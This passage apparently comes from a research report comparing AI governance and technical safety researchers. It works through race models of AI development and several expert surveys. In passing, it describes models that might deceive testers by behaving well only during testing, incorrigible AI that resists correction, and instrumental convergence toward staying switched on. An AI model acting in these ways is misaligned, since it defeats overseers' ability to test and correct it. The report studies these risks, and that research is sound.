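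Dafoe does see a likeness between the two problems. A company that maximises profit can behave like an AI system that maximises a badly chosen target. His examples are Volkswagen, which deceived regulators about its cars' emissions, and Enron, which falsified its accounts. Governments respond to such companies with laws, inspectors and courts, and can't retrain a company the way an engineer retrains a model. He adds that powerful AI might be harder to control than a company, because companies contain people with common sense and because an AI system could be more intelligent than the institutions that oversee it.

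Dafoe also thinks that building the right institutions is plausibly "close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks, and that without them humanity may need a technical miracle. Some technical researchers would give technical work that central role instead. One wrote in a recent online forum exchange that even roughly the best outcome from governance only buys time, and that the ultimate solution has to come from technical research. These views are partly compatible, since Dafoe's institutions would presumably include some that make developers do the technical work, and the technical researcher also wanted investment in governance. They differ in how hard they expect the technical work to be once somebody has the time and money to do it.

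The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project should count as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This definition would put proposals for governing AI in the same field as experiments on language models, along with research on bias and privacy. They argue that such boundaries matter in practice because they affect what researchers have to read, whom they work with and whom governments treat as experts. Their argument is about where people ought to draw the boundary, and they say that AI safety researchers often draw it more narrowly, around catastrophic risks from future systems.

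### What counts as evidence

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe how technical researchers study models. The simplest method is to observe a model's behavior. Researchers give many models the same tasks and compare the scores, or they try to make a model produce hate speech or instructions for making a dangerous chemical. In red-teaming, testers play an ill-intentioned user. They first write down what this attacker wants, knows and can do, because safeguards that stop a curious teenager may not stop a professional criminal.

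Many researchers doubt that such tests will be enough for more capable models, because a model that could deceive its testers might behave well only during testing. Interpretability research is partly a response to this worry. If researchers can work out how a model turns inputs into outputs, they can predict how it will behave in cases they have not tried.

Other experiments test methods of supervision. It is hard for people to check the work of a model that knows more than they do, and one proposed remedy is debate. The model defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, and a person judges who won. To find out whether this or any other method works, researchers can use a design called sandwiching:

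1. They choose a task at which the model is better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert.
2. An ordinary person uses the method to get good answers from the model, without help from the expert.
3. The expert marks the answers.

Good marks suggest that the ordinary person successfully supervised a model with more knowledge than she had. But researchers want to use the method on tasks where no human expert exists, and they can't confirm that it works there.

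Technical researchers sometimes use proof as well. A proof can guarantee that an algorithm has some property in every case, including cases nobody has tested. The guarantee holds only if the proof's assumptions are true of the real system, and for a large language model those assumptions are often difficult to state precisely, let alone check.

Governance researchers can rarely run experiments on their main questions. They cannot, for example, start two AI races between the United States and China, one with a treaty and one without, and compare the outcomes. Instead, they study earlier cases. Dafoe recommends learning from failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear weapons under international control, which the Soviet Union would not accept. He also warns that we may learn little about AI from such cases, because AI involves different countries, private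 companies and much broader interests. He adds that clear successes in governing a technology are rare.

A historical analogy is useful to the extent that the two cases share the features that shaped the outcome. The failure of the Baruch Plan is relevant to an agreement on AI if it failed because neither side could trust the other to disarm, since distrust would also be a problem for AI. It is much less relevant if the reasons were peculiar to Stalin's government. Historians can use documents to argue over which explanation is right, and new documents sometimes settle a point. But a researcher who already favours a treaty will more easily remember treaties that worked than treaties that failed.

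Legal analysis has yet another set of standards. In Alan Chan's paper on the EU's AI Act and labels for agents, the evidence is the wording of one article and its place in the rest of the law, and a court could eventually decide the question. An experiment would not help answer it, though tests with real users might show a good deal about whether such labels would make anyone safer.

In a third kind of argument, governance researchers infer what each party will do from what it wants. Leonard Dung and a co-author argue this way in a 2025 draft paper against the view that powerful states should, in their own interest, hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can reason across many domains, before their rivals do. They say proponents of this view underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives to racing. A critic could dispute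 any of these claims, probably with a mixture of history, economics and technical findings.

Both groups are trying to learn about systems that do not exist yet, and their methods partly overlap. Governance researchers also count and measure, as CSET did with the Chinese military's contracts, and Dafoe's agenda includes statistical models, expert surveys and testable forecasts. Technical researchers, too, rely on analogy whenever they infer from today's models how later ones will behave.

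Researchers probably find mistakes faster in technical work. A colleague who doubts a result about a published model can often repeat the test within weeks. A mistaken claim about how China would respond to export controls may go undetected until China responds, and even then people will disagree about why it responded as it did. Technical results are therefore more reliable about the model tested, but that does not show which group is right on questions such as whether a company will delay a profitable release.

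The two groups would have different tests of validity, in Haas's sense, if they applied different standards to the same claim, for example if governance researchers dismissed a sound experiment on deception because it conflicted with a historical analogy. But they can use history for one question and experiments for another and still agree on what evidence would settle each.

### A race in which a developer can buy safety

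In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman express a governance argument of this kind as a mathematical model. They published it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI later began, and Dafoe's agenda cites it when warning that competitors may neglect safety.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

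Each team has a level of enmity towards the others, e, which also runs from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. How careful can the leader afford to be? If it chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − D. That would give the second team an expected value of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to a rival. Overtaking does not pay as long as

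s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses s = D/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could overtake it at just under 0.5. Overtaking would be worth about 0.5 to the second team, and letting the leader win only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so it would cut its precautions and overtake. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. The second team can then expect 0.3 whether or not it overtakes, so it has no reason to take the extra risk.

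If enmity falls to 0.3, the leading team can take full precautions with the same lead. The second team could still win by cutting its own safety to 0.7, but the leader's success is now worth 0.7 to it, so it would gain nothing. The drop in enmity alone reduces the risk to zero, although nobody has learned anything new about how to make AI safe.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it would help to reduce enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Having fewer teams usually helps too. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, capabilities vary between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/n, where n is the number of teams. The risk is then 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

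In this model, if the two teams in that example learned each other's capabilities, the average risk would rise from 50 to about 67 per cent, because a close race tempts both to cut corners. This gives governance researchers who want rivals to be open with each other some reason to worry. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also damage the trust that agreements depend on.

Their result is a proof in the sense that its conclusions follow from its assumptions. But the teams in it are imaginary, and nobody can measure the enmity between two AI companies on a scale from 0 to 1, so the number 0.6 doesn't estimate anything. The model is useful for showing which assumption a conclusion depends on. The most important one here is in the definition of s, which assumes that a team that takes every precaution is certain to succeed. Safety requires sacrifices in the model, but any team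 willing to make them can be safe.

### If full precautions work only half the time

Suppose instead that nobody knows how to make AI reliably safe, so even full precautions succeed only half the time. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider this case, which is added here as an illustration. A winner with precautions s now succeeds with probability s/2.

The second team compares (s − D)/2 with s(1 − e)/2. Since both sides are halved, the comparison comes out as before, and the leader still chooses s = D/e. The risk, however, is now 1 − s/2. With a lead of 0.3 the results are:

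| Enmity | Leader's precautions | Risk if full precautions always work | Risk if they work half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 50% |

Reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.3 now cuts the risk from 70 to 50 per cent, whereas before it removed the risk. More trust between the teams would not lower it further, because the leader is already taking every precaution it knows of. The risk can fall below 50 per cent only if somebody finds better safety methods or the teams stop.

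The original model cannot represent stopping, since some team always wins. One can add it by supposing that each team values a world without the AI at 0.6. A team that builds the AI alone, with full precautions, can expect only 0.5, so neither team wants to build if each is confident that the other will hold off. But with enmity at 0.3, a leader that expects the other team to build regardless will build first, because it gets 0.5 by doing so and only 0.35 (half of 0.7) by standing aside.

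On these assumptions, the teams need inspections and trust to reassure them about each other, because none of them secretly wants to build while the others wait. They also need to agree on how likely precautions are to work. A team that believes full precautions work 80 per cent of the time will prefer building to waiting, however well the inspections go. Technical evidence about how hard it is to make AI safe would therefore matter directly to the negotiations.

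### Wei Dai's observation

In 2019 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, suggested that governance and technical researchers differed on this assumption. He had posted on an online forum to ask where people were discussing global coordination on AI. A source told him that much of the discussion was private, partly because papers take time to write and partly because people feared spreading dangerous ideas. Someone then showed him some of the unpublished documents.

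All the governance drafts he saw seemed to assume that, with a reasonable investment in safety, a developer could build AGI that was safe and performed about as well as less safe systems. On that assumption, the main problem is a race to the bottom, in which some developers spend too little on safety in order to get ahead. Technical researchers, meanwhile, were discussing the possibility that no feasible investment would be enough, in which case the world might at some point have to coordinate to stop, limit or slow the development or use of AI.

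The governance drafts were thus close to the original race model, while the technical discussion was closer to the variant. The difference affects what a governance researcher should work on. If safe AI is affordable, she can look for ways to make developers pay for it, such as standards or liability for harm. If it isn't, she has to ask who could halt development, how anyone could verify that it had stopped, and when the halt should end.

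Two readers said the observation seemed right. One thought it was true of governance people who were not much involved in technical alignment, and made an exception for Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the race model. By then Bostrom had also co-written a paper on controlling an AI system that only answers questions, so he knew both kinds of work.

One respondent proposed conveying the technical researchers' doubts to governance researchers by convincing people at a few organisations, including OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, that safe and competitive AI was impossible, and letting them pass it on. Wei Dai thought this too simple. He knew of at least one person who had left a safety organisation partly because the problem had come to seem too hard, and another who had privately admitted having little idea how their research would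 ever contribute to safe, competitive AI. He said most safety researchers did not think it was their job to produce evidence that the problem was hard, and if only a few of them spoke up, governance researchers would probably dismiss them as outliers.

Another reader replied that this was "pretty strongly different from my impressions", but saw no way to resolve the disagreement without discussing particular people. The reader seems to have been objecting to Wei Dai's suggestion that many technical researchers had doubts they kept to themselves, and did not directly address his description of the governance drafts.

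Someone who claimed to be about midway between Wei Dai and the typical governance researcher gave a fuller answer. This person put the chances at about 10 per cent for transformative general AI within 20 years, about 6 per cent for an incorrigible one (one that would resist correction), and only about 5 per cent for the extreme cooperation that Wei Dai had in mind. They thought it would be good if more people worked on such cooperation, but that many governance researchers could reasonably pursue more modest goals and build up their credibility.

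On those figures, general AI that arrived within 20 years would have a 60% chance of being incorrigible. So someone could share the technical researchers' pessimism about alignment and still find the governance researchers' priorities sensible, because the danger seemed fairly distant and a global halt seemed out of reach. Someone who expects general AI much sooner would have to weigh these considerations again.

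This evidence is limited. Wei Dai called his sample small, though he thought it at least somewhat representative. The documents were private, so nobody outside could check his reading of them, and a handful of forum replies can't substitute for a survey. Dafoe's agenda, published the year before, is also evidence against the idea that governance researchers took safe AI for granted. In it, he asks how difficult safe AI would be, warns that alignment methods could fail irreversibly in ways nobody has thought of, and includes a section on avoiding or ending a race. But he raises these as questions, and researchers who need an answer before they can write about treaties or standards may well adopt the convenient one.

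Technical researchers face a similar complaint, that they think solving alignment would be enough to make AI beneficial. An alignment researcher rejected this in another forum discussion, saying that practically every colleague who came to mind talked about governance and races to the bottom all the time. If so, both groups are interested in competition, and Wei Dai saw a narrower disagreement about how far spending can improve safety.

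### Has work on halting AI closed the gap?

People used to discuss a halt mainly in private documents, but in 2023 an online debate about pausing AI brought several proposals into the open. The participants disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible and whether it would do more good than harm. They agreed to some extent on what a successful pause would require. Governments would ban models above a certain size, such as those trained with more computation than GPT-4, and monitor the advanced chips needed to train them. They would also refuse to sell these chips to countries outside the agreement. These are the kind of governance questions that Wei Dai had found missing.

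Dung's 2025 draft challenges another part of the older picture, the belief that states have a strong interest in winning the race. If he and his co-author are right, some of the pressure in the race model arises because governments overestimate the value of winning, and they could reduce it by reassessing that value.

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026), who has surveyed AI researchers with Dafoe, goes further and asks what makes it so hard to agree not to build more dangerous AI. She suspects that people accept the difficulty too readily because talk of arms races and game theory makes it sound plausible. She points out that several people in the race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. In the variant with a value for stopping, that would be a hopeful sign, since two teams that both prefer waiting need only convince each other that they will wait. It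 would be less hopeful if each team thought its own precautions were much better than everyone else's.

Disagreement about a halt now also divides people within AI safety. In the forum debate *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, commenters discuss the difference between people who never want superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) to be built and people who would accept it once it can be built safely. One commenter considers these groups allies for now, even if they don't always recognise it. Technical training doesn't determine someone's position either. The technical researcher who thinks governance can only buy time nevertheless signed a public statement on superintelligence organised by the Future of Life Institute.

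So the gap has narrowed in one respect. A governance researcher in 2026 almost certainly knows that some people think safe AI may be unaffordable, and can find published arguments about what to do in that case. Whether governance researchers have changed their working assumptions is harder to say. Grace made her case on a personal blog, and Dung's paper is an argument about the interests of states. Neither shows what a typical researcher at GovAI, CSET or RAND assumes when writing about safety standards or export controls. One could find out by collecting recent papers from such places and checking whether each recommendation would still make sense if full precautions worked only half the time.

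## Do the two groups disagree about AI risk and what to do about it?

A report on export controls rarely reveals what its author thinks about alignment, but surveys and interviews can cover both topics. Several researchers have surveyed or interviewed AI experts since 2020, but most grouped them by profession or employer. Only two small surveys recorded who worked on governance and who worked on technical safety in a way that allows some comparison, so most of the evidence about the two groups is indirect.

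### The LEAP panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks the same people for numerical forecasts about AI. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 who work on AI policy. Among the policy group's best-represented employers are RAND, CSET, GovAI and IAPS, but also the Brookings Institution, a general think tank, and AI Now, which is known for its criticism of large technology companies. The group is therefore broader than AI governance as GovAI practises it. The panel also had 60 superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

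The first three waves of questions covered topics such as how much electricity AI will use and how soon it will help solve famous problems in mathematics. The institute took the forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, and compared the four expert groups in pairs. It found a statistically significant difference in only 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8 per cent, and concluded that the groups largely predict similar futures.

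The institute counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. So even if all four groups held identical views, we would expect about 20 of the 408 comparisons to be significant by chance (408 × 0.05 = 20.4). The institute found 32. If the comparisons were independent of each other, the number significant by chance would have a standard deviation of √(408 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4, and 32 or more would occur only about one time in a hundred. That would suggest that a few of the differences were real.

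But the comparisons are not independent. Four groups make six pairs, so the 408 comparisons cover only 68 forecasts. If the policy group happens to give high answers to one question, it may differ from all three other groups at once. And someone who expects fast progress in mathematics probably expects it in drug discovery too, so a few extra optimists in one group would affect many questions. False alarms therefore come in clusters. If, to exaggerate, the six comparisons on each forecast always came out the same way, we would still expect about 20 false alarms, but the standard deviation would rise to nearly 11, and 32 would not be unusual. Without knowing how strongly the comparisons are correlated, we can't tell whether 32 is more than chance would plausibly produce.

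The total also doesn't show how the 32 differences are spread across the six pairs of groups. If all 32 were between policy experts and computer scientists, those two groups would differ on nearly half of the 68 forecasts. This is unlikely, because the institute said it saw no systematic differences.

The panel was probably large enough to reveal a difference between the two groups, unless the difference was small. The institute found that superforecasters differed from the experts on about 30 per cent of forecasts, mostly because the superforecasters expected less progress. Judging by group sizes alone, comparing 76 computer scientists with 119 policy experts is about as sensitive as comparing 60 superforecasters with 339 experts. The institute would therefore probably have noticed if the computer scientists and policy experts had disagreed as often.

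Individual experts disagreed a great deal. The most confident quarter gave a probability of at least 81 per cent that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of very hard problems in mathematics, while the least confident quarter gave 30 per cent or less. There was about as much disagreement inside each group as between them, which looks like what we would expect of a single community. But the economists fit this pattern too, and nobody would place labour economists and alignment researchers in one epistemic community just because they make similar forecasts about electricity.

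LEAP also doesn't quite compare the right people. The institute chose its computer scientists for their standing in the field as a whole (41 of the 76 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions), and most do not work on safety. Some technical safety researchers may be in the industry group, but only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The questions were also about what will happen, and two people who both expect AI to transform science by 2040 can still want opposite laws.

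### Criticism of the scenario question

One of the first questions drew published criticism. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one as closest to reality when that date came. The average expert predicted 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow.

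*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that even the survey's slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists could not choose "less than this", and the critique suggested that the scenarios might raise their expectations. One of the researchers behind the survey replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

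The critic also objected that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities. Each answer is a predicted share of the panel's votes. Someone who thinks 30 per cent of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30 whether they are 51 or 99 per cent sure of that prediction, so the answer doesn't show how likely they think slow progress is. The institute changed its wording after this criticism.

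These problems matter more for the overall numbers than for differences between the groups. All the groups saw the same scenarios, so a misleading baseline would probably shift all their answers in the same direction, though it could still hide a difference by drawing the answers closer together. The wording of a question can also change answers enormously. The critic cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were given examples such as being struck by lightning.

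### LEAP in 2026

The panel has since considered questions closer to governance, including security and geopolitics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of a global AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. The institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

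In explaining their answers, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a catastrophe on this scale could happen. This is a question about how governments behave, in which computer scientists have no special expertise.

The median expert also saw a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but these had already been released, so the suspension did not settle the question. Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to the powers that the EU's AI Act gives regulators. Others thought that voluntary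 restraint by companies would replace government action.

The institute's summary compares experts with superforecasters and the public but does not separate policy experts from computer scientists, so it provides no evidence about which of the two is more worried about catastrophe. Asking the same questions again may allow a better comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first repeated questions, which are about how AI will affect society by 2040. It would be some evidence that policy experts and computer scientists share tests of validity if both changed their forecasts in similar ways after a year of the same news, and some evidence against it if only one group did.

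The two groups can agree and still be wrong. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). The two groups may therefore hold similar views partly because both underestimated progress.

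### Surveys inside the field

Some smaller surveys went only to people who work on risks from AI. Their samples are closer to the two groups this report compares, but the first two surveys were done before ChatGPT and are now outdated.

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers at organisations such as CSET, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) and to say how likely various causes were. In three of the five scenarios, AI systems pursue the wrong goals: a single hostile system quickly takes over the world, many systems come to seek influence, or systems chase targets that are easy to measure and humanity gradually loses control. The other two are a war made possible by AI and deliberate misuse.

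Clarke and colleagues published results only for the whole sample, so their results can't show whether the two groups share causal beliefs. Separate results would have been a good test, because alignment research bears directly on the first three scenarios, while Dafoe's agenda for governance research gives war and misuse a large place. If governance researchers had put most of their probability on war and misuse, and technical researchers had put most of theirs on AI with the wrong goals, that would have been good evidence for two communities.

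The pooled results show considerable disagreement. The median probabilities for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, with 20 per cent for "other scenarios". But every scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, and 89 per cent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 per cent or less. Respondents' median confidence in their own estimates was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. A split between governance and technical researchers could produce this spread, but so could disagreement within each group.

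In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people, and 44 replied. The first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20 and 30 per cent. Respondents could tick a box for technical safety research, one for governance or strategy research, or both.

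Bensinger shared the answers without a full analysis, but he counted how many people answered the first question with a probability above 10 per cent. At the research organisations he was most interested in, 10 of 15 technical safety researchers did so. Adding respondents who worked on governance or strategy brought the count to 11 of 19, so only one of those four gave an answer above 10 per cent. The technical researchers appeared more worried about a shortage of technical research, but with groups of 15 and four, a gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in six.

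Answers differed far more by employer. The five respondents from MIRI put the risk in the second question at 80 per cent on average, and those from OpenAI put it at 21 per cent. Because Bensinger had sent the survey to MIRI's research team, a few MIRI staff could have made technical researchers as a whole look more pessimistic than they were.

One respondent, who gave 20 per cent to the first question and 90 per cent to the second, thought that AI would very probably not do what its developers intended, but that technical research was only one of many things needed to prevent that. Another, who answered 26 and 66 per cent, worried that developers might apply a good solution badly or skip it because of competition. Both explanations for the gap between the two answers are arguments for governance research, and they come from people who took misalignment very seriously.

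The median risk in Bensinger's second question was three times the 10 per cent that Clarke and colleagues found for existential catastrophe from AI, even though Clarke's question also covered misuse and so should have produced higher answers. MIRI staff made up a larger share of Bensinger's sample (five of the 27 people who named an employer, against one of 43 in Clarke's survey). Clarke and colleagues also offered a list of possible answers, with 14 below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal. Sampling and wording can thus easily change the results by more than any difference we hope to find between governance and technical researchers.

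### Whom should the field recruit?

The most direct comparison is a 2023 survey by Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism. They invited 54 AI safety experts to answer it for a meeting called the Meta Coordination Forum, and 19 did. Eight worked only on governance, eight only on technical safety, and three on both. The respondents included grant-makers and people who recruit for the field as well as researchers.

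The two groups wanted much the same recruits. Governance respondents were keenest on information security experts, followed by current policymakers, with promising doctoral students in machine learning and graduate policy students tied for third. For technical respondents, information security experts and doctoral students in machine learning tied for first, ahead of current policymakers and academics in machine learning or computer science. Each group slightly favoured people from its own field but also wanted people from the other, as one would expect from a division of labour. Governance respondents would have no reason to want more doctoral students in machine learning if they thought technical research was irrelevant.

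The two groups differed more about effective altruism. Governance respondents agreed much more strongly that AI safety should include many more people who are not interested in the movement. The reason may be practical, since someone who needs support from ministers of several parties has a stronger interest in a broad coalition than someone who trains models, for whom a colleague's philosophy of charity matters little. If so, the groups disagreed about tactics and could still have shared all four of Haas's elements.

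Justen and colleagues warned that their sample best represented experts well known to experienced staff at their own organisation, and that the differences between the groups might not be meaningful. A governance researcher with no ties to effective altruism was unlikely to be invited. This biases the survey towards agreement because it leaves out many of the people most likely to hold a different view of AI.

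### What should AI companies do?

Haas's fourth element is a common policy aim. The most detailed evidence on that comes from a GovAI survey about what companies trying to build AGI should do, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Of the 92 experts asked, 51 replied. They rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

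All but one of the practices had majority support among respondents, and the average rating was 1.39. Several practices each had 98 per cent support, including tests for dangerous capabilities before release and outside audits of models. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording increased agreement. People who agree that a company should commission an audit may still disagree about who should do it, what the auditors may see and whether a bad result should stop a release.

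People at AI companies gave the safety measures an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Schuett and colleagues found that the company respondents' ratings were significantly higher than either other group's. But this finding is unreliable because the test pooled all the ratings, so one person's answers to 50 questions counted as 50 separate opinions. A few enthusiasts could have made a whole group look different.

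The published numbers are also inconsistent. The test counts the pairs of ratings, one from each group, in which the first group's rating is higher. For companies and civil society, Schuett and colleagues report a count of 1,106,715. But they give the group sizes as 25 and 13, and with at most 50 ratings per person, there can be only 812,500 pairs. Either the group sizes are wrong or some ratings went into the test more than once.

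They found no significant difference between sectors on any single practice, though with groups this small they could have detected only large ones. Even so, some of the averages are interesting:

| Practice | AI companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let other AI companies scrutinise one's models | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
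| Notify a suitable government body before release | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify affected parties before release | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

People at the companies were less supportive than others of notifying governments. They were also less supportive of pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities, with an average of 1.4 against 1.9 for everyone else. Both practices could lead to a product being delayed, either by someone outside the company or because of a test result. If the differences are real, they may reflect employers' interests.

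The survey can't show whether governance researchers and technical researchers agree, because each sector contains both. A company respondent might work on governance, and a nonprofit respondent might run experiments on models. But both groups were invited, and respondents disagreed with fewer than 5 per cent of the statements they rated, so the two groups are unlikely to have wanted opposite things, at least at this level of generality.

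### Red lines and transparency

There is disagreement about more specific rules. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 about the possibility that AI will take over AI research and so speed up its own development. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. None had a job in governance. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

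The interviewers asked about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Researchers were divided, and even supporters saw three difficulties. The first is defining the line. A limit such as "no AI may improve itself" is too vague to enforce, since programmers have used software to improve other software for decades. A precise limit, such as a score on a test, is enforceable but may have little to do with the danger. The second is verification, which one company researcher called "a nightmare". The third is timing, because a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless.

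Governance researchers face the same problems with compute thresholds, since a figure that seems sensible today may soon cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones. The technical researchers in these interviews weighed the trade-offs much as a policy analyst would. They may disagree with particular governance researchers about red lines, but for reasons that both sides would recognise.

Some of those who doubted red lines preferred transparency, with companies reporting how far they had automated their own research and what they used their unreleased models for. Such reports would inform governments without committing them to a fixed rule while the technology was changing quickly. Half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear prediction expected companies to keep for internal use the models that can speed up AI research. Outsiders would know little about these models unless companies had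 to report on them.

It is less clear how many held this view. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all the researchers favoured measures based on transparency, but in their results they count only five who clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds. Both can be true, since a person can want both reporting rules and red lines. The safest reading is that transparency met little opposition and that a few researchers volunteered that they preferred it to thresholds.

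Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through professional contacts or recommendations. Field, who conducted the interviews, developed the coding categories alone, and the team used the AI system Claude to sort researchers' positions on some questions. The counts are therefore rough. The reasons people gave are more useful, because the strength of an objection to red lines does not depend on how many people share it.

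### Does employer matter more than discipline?

The sharpest disagreement in these interviews was between researchers at the leading AI companies and academics, two groups with much the same training. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they discussed the prospect regularly at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One researcher said that raising it in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

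Researchers offered several explanations. People at the companies had seen colleagues' doubts about AI progress proved wrong year after year. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember how often AI has disappointed. Companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and have a financial motive to encourage that belief. If either of the last two explanations is right, people at the companies need not have been persuaded by better evidence they saw at work.

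In LEAP, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic difference between its computer scientists, most of whom are academics, and its industry group. It said that this raised questions about the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster progress. The two findings may be compatible, because only about a quarter of LEAP's industry group worked for the five leading companies it names, and the group's average could hide their views. The interviews may also exaggerate the divide, since 16 people (seven company researchers and nine academics) are a small sample of two sectors.

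Another possibility is that familiarity with arguments about AI safety divides experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, most of them academics. He asked how well they knew concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. He also asked how far they agreed with various statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

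| Statement | Safety researchers | Other academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

All three groups had experience or training in machine learning, but the safety researchers' answers were far from those of the other two groups, which were close to each other. Knowledge of machine learning evidently doesn't determine people's answers, or the academics and safety researchers would have given similar ones.

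However, safety researchers made up only 9.3 per cent of the sample, and their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, where Field carried out the survey, so they may represent that fellowship's participants better than technical safety researchers in general.

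Across the whole sample, people who were more familiar with safety concepts also tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Among those who knew the idea of scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) at least fairly well, 15 per cent thought that we could always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was only −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. People may also read more about safety because they are already worried.

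Field directly tested the effect of reading by giving people one of four short texts at random, three on the dangers of advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. He found no clear difference between the texts in how much readers changed their minds. Participants read an excerpt for only a few minutes, so the experiment can't show how a year among safety researchers would affect them. But it does suggest that not knowing a definition wasn't the only thing keeping sceptics from being concerned.

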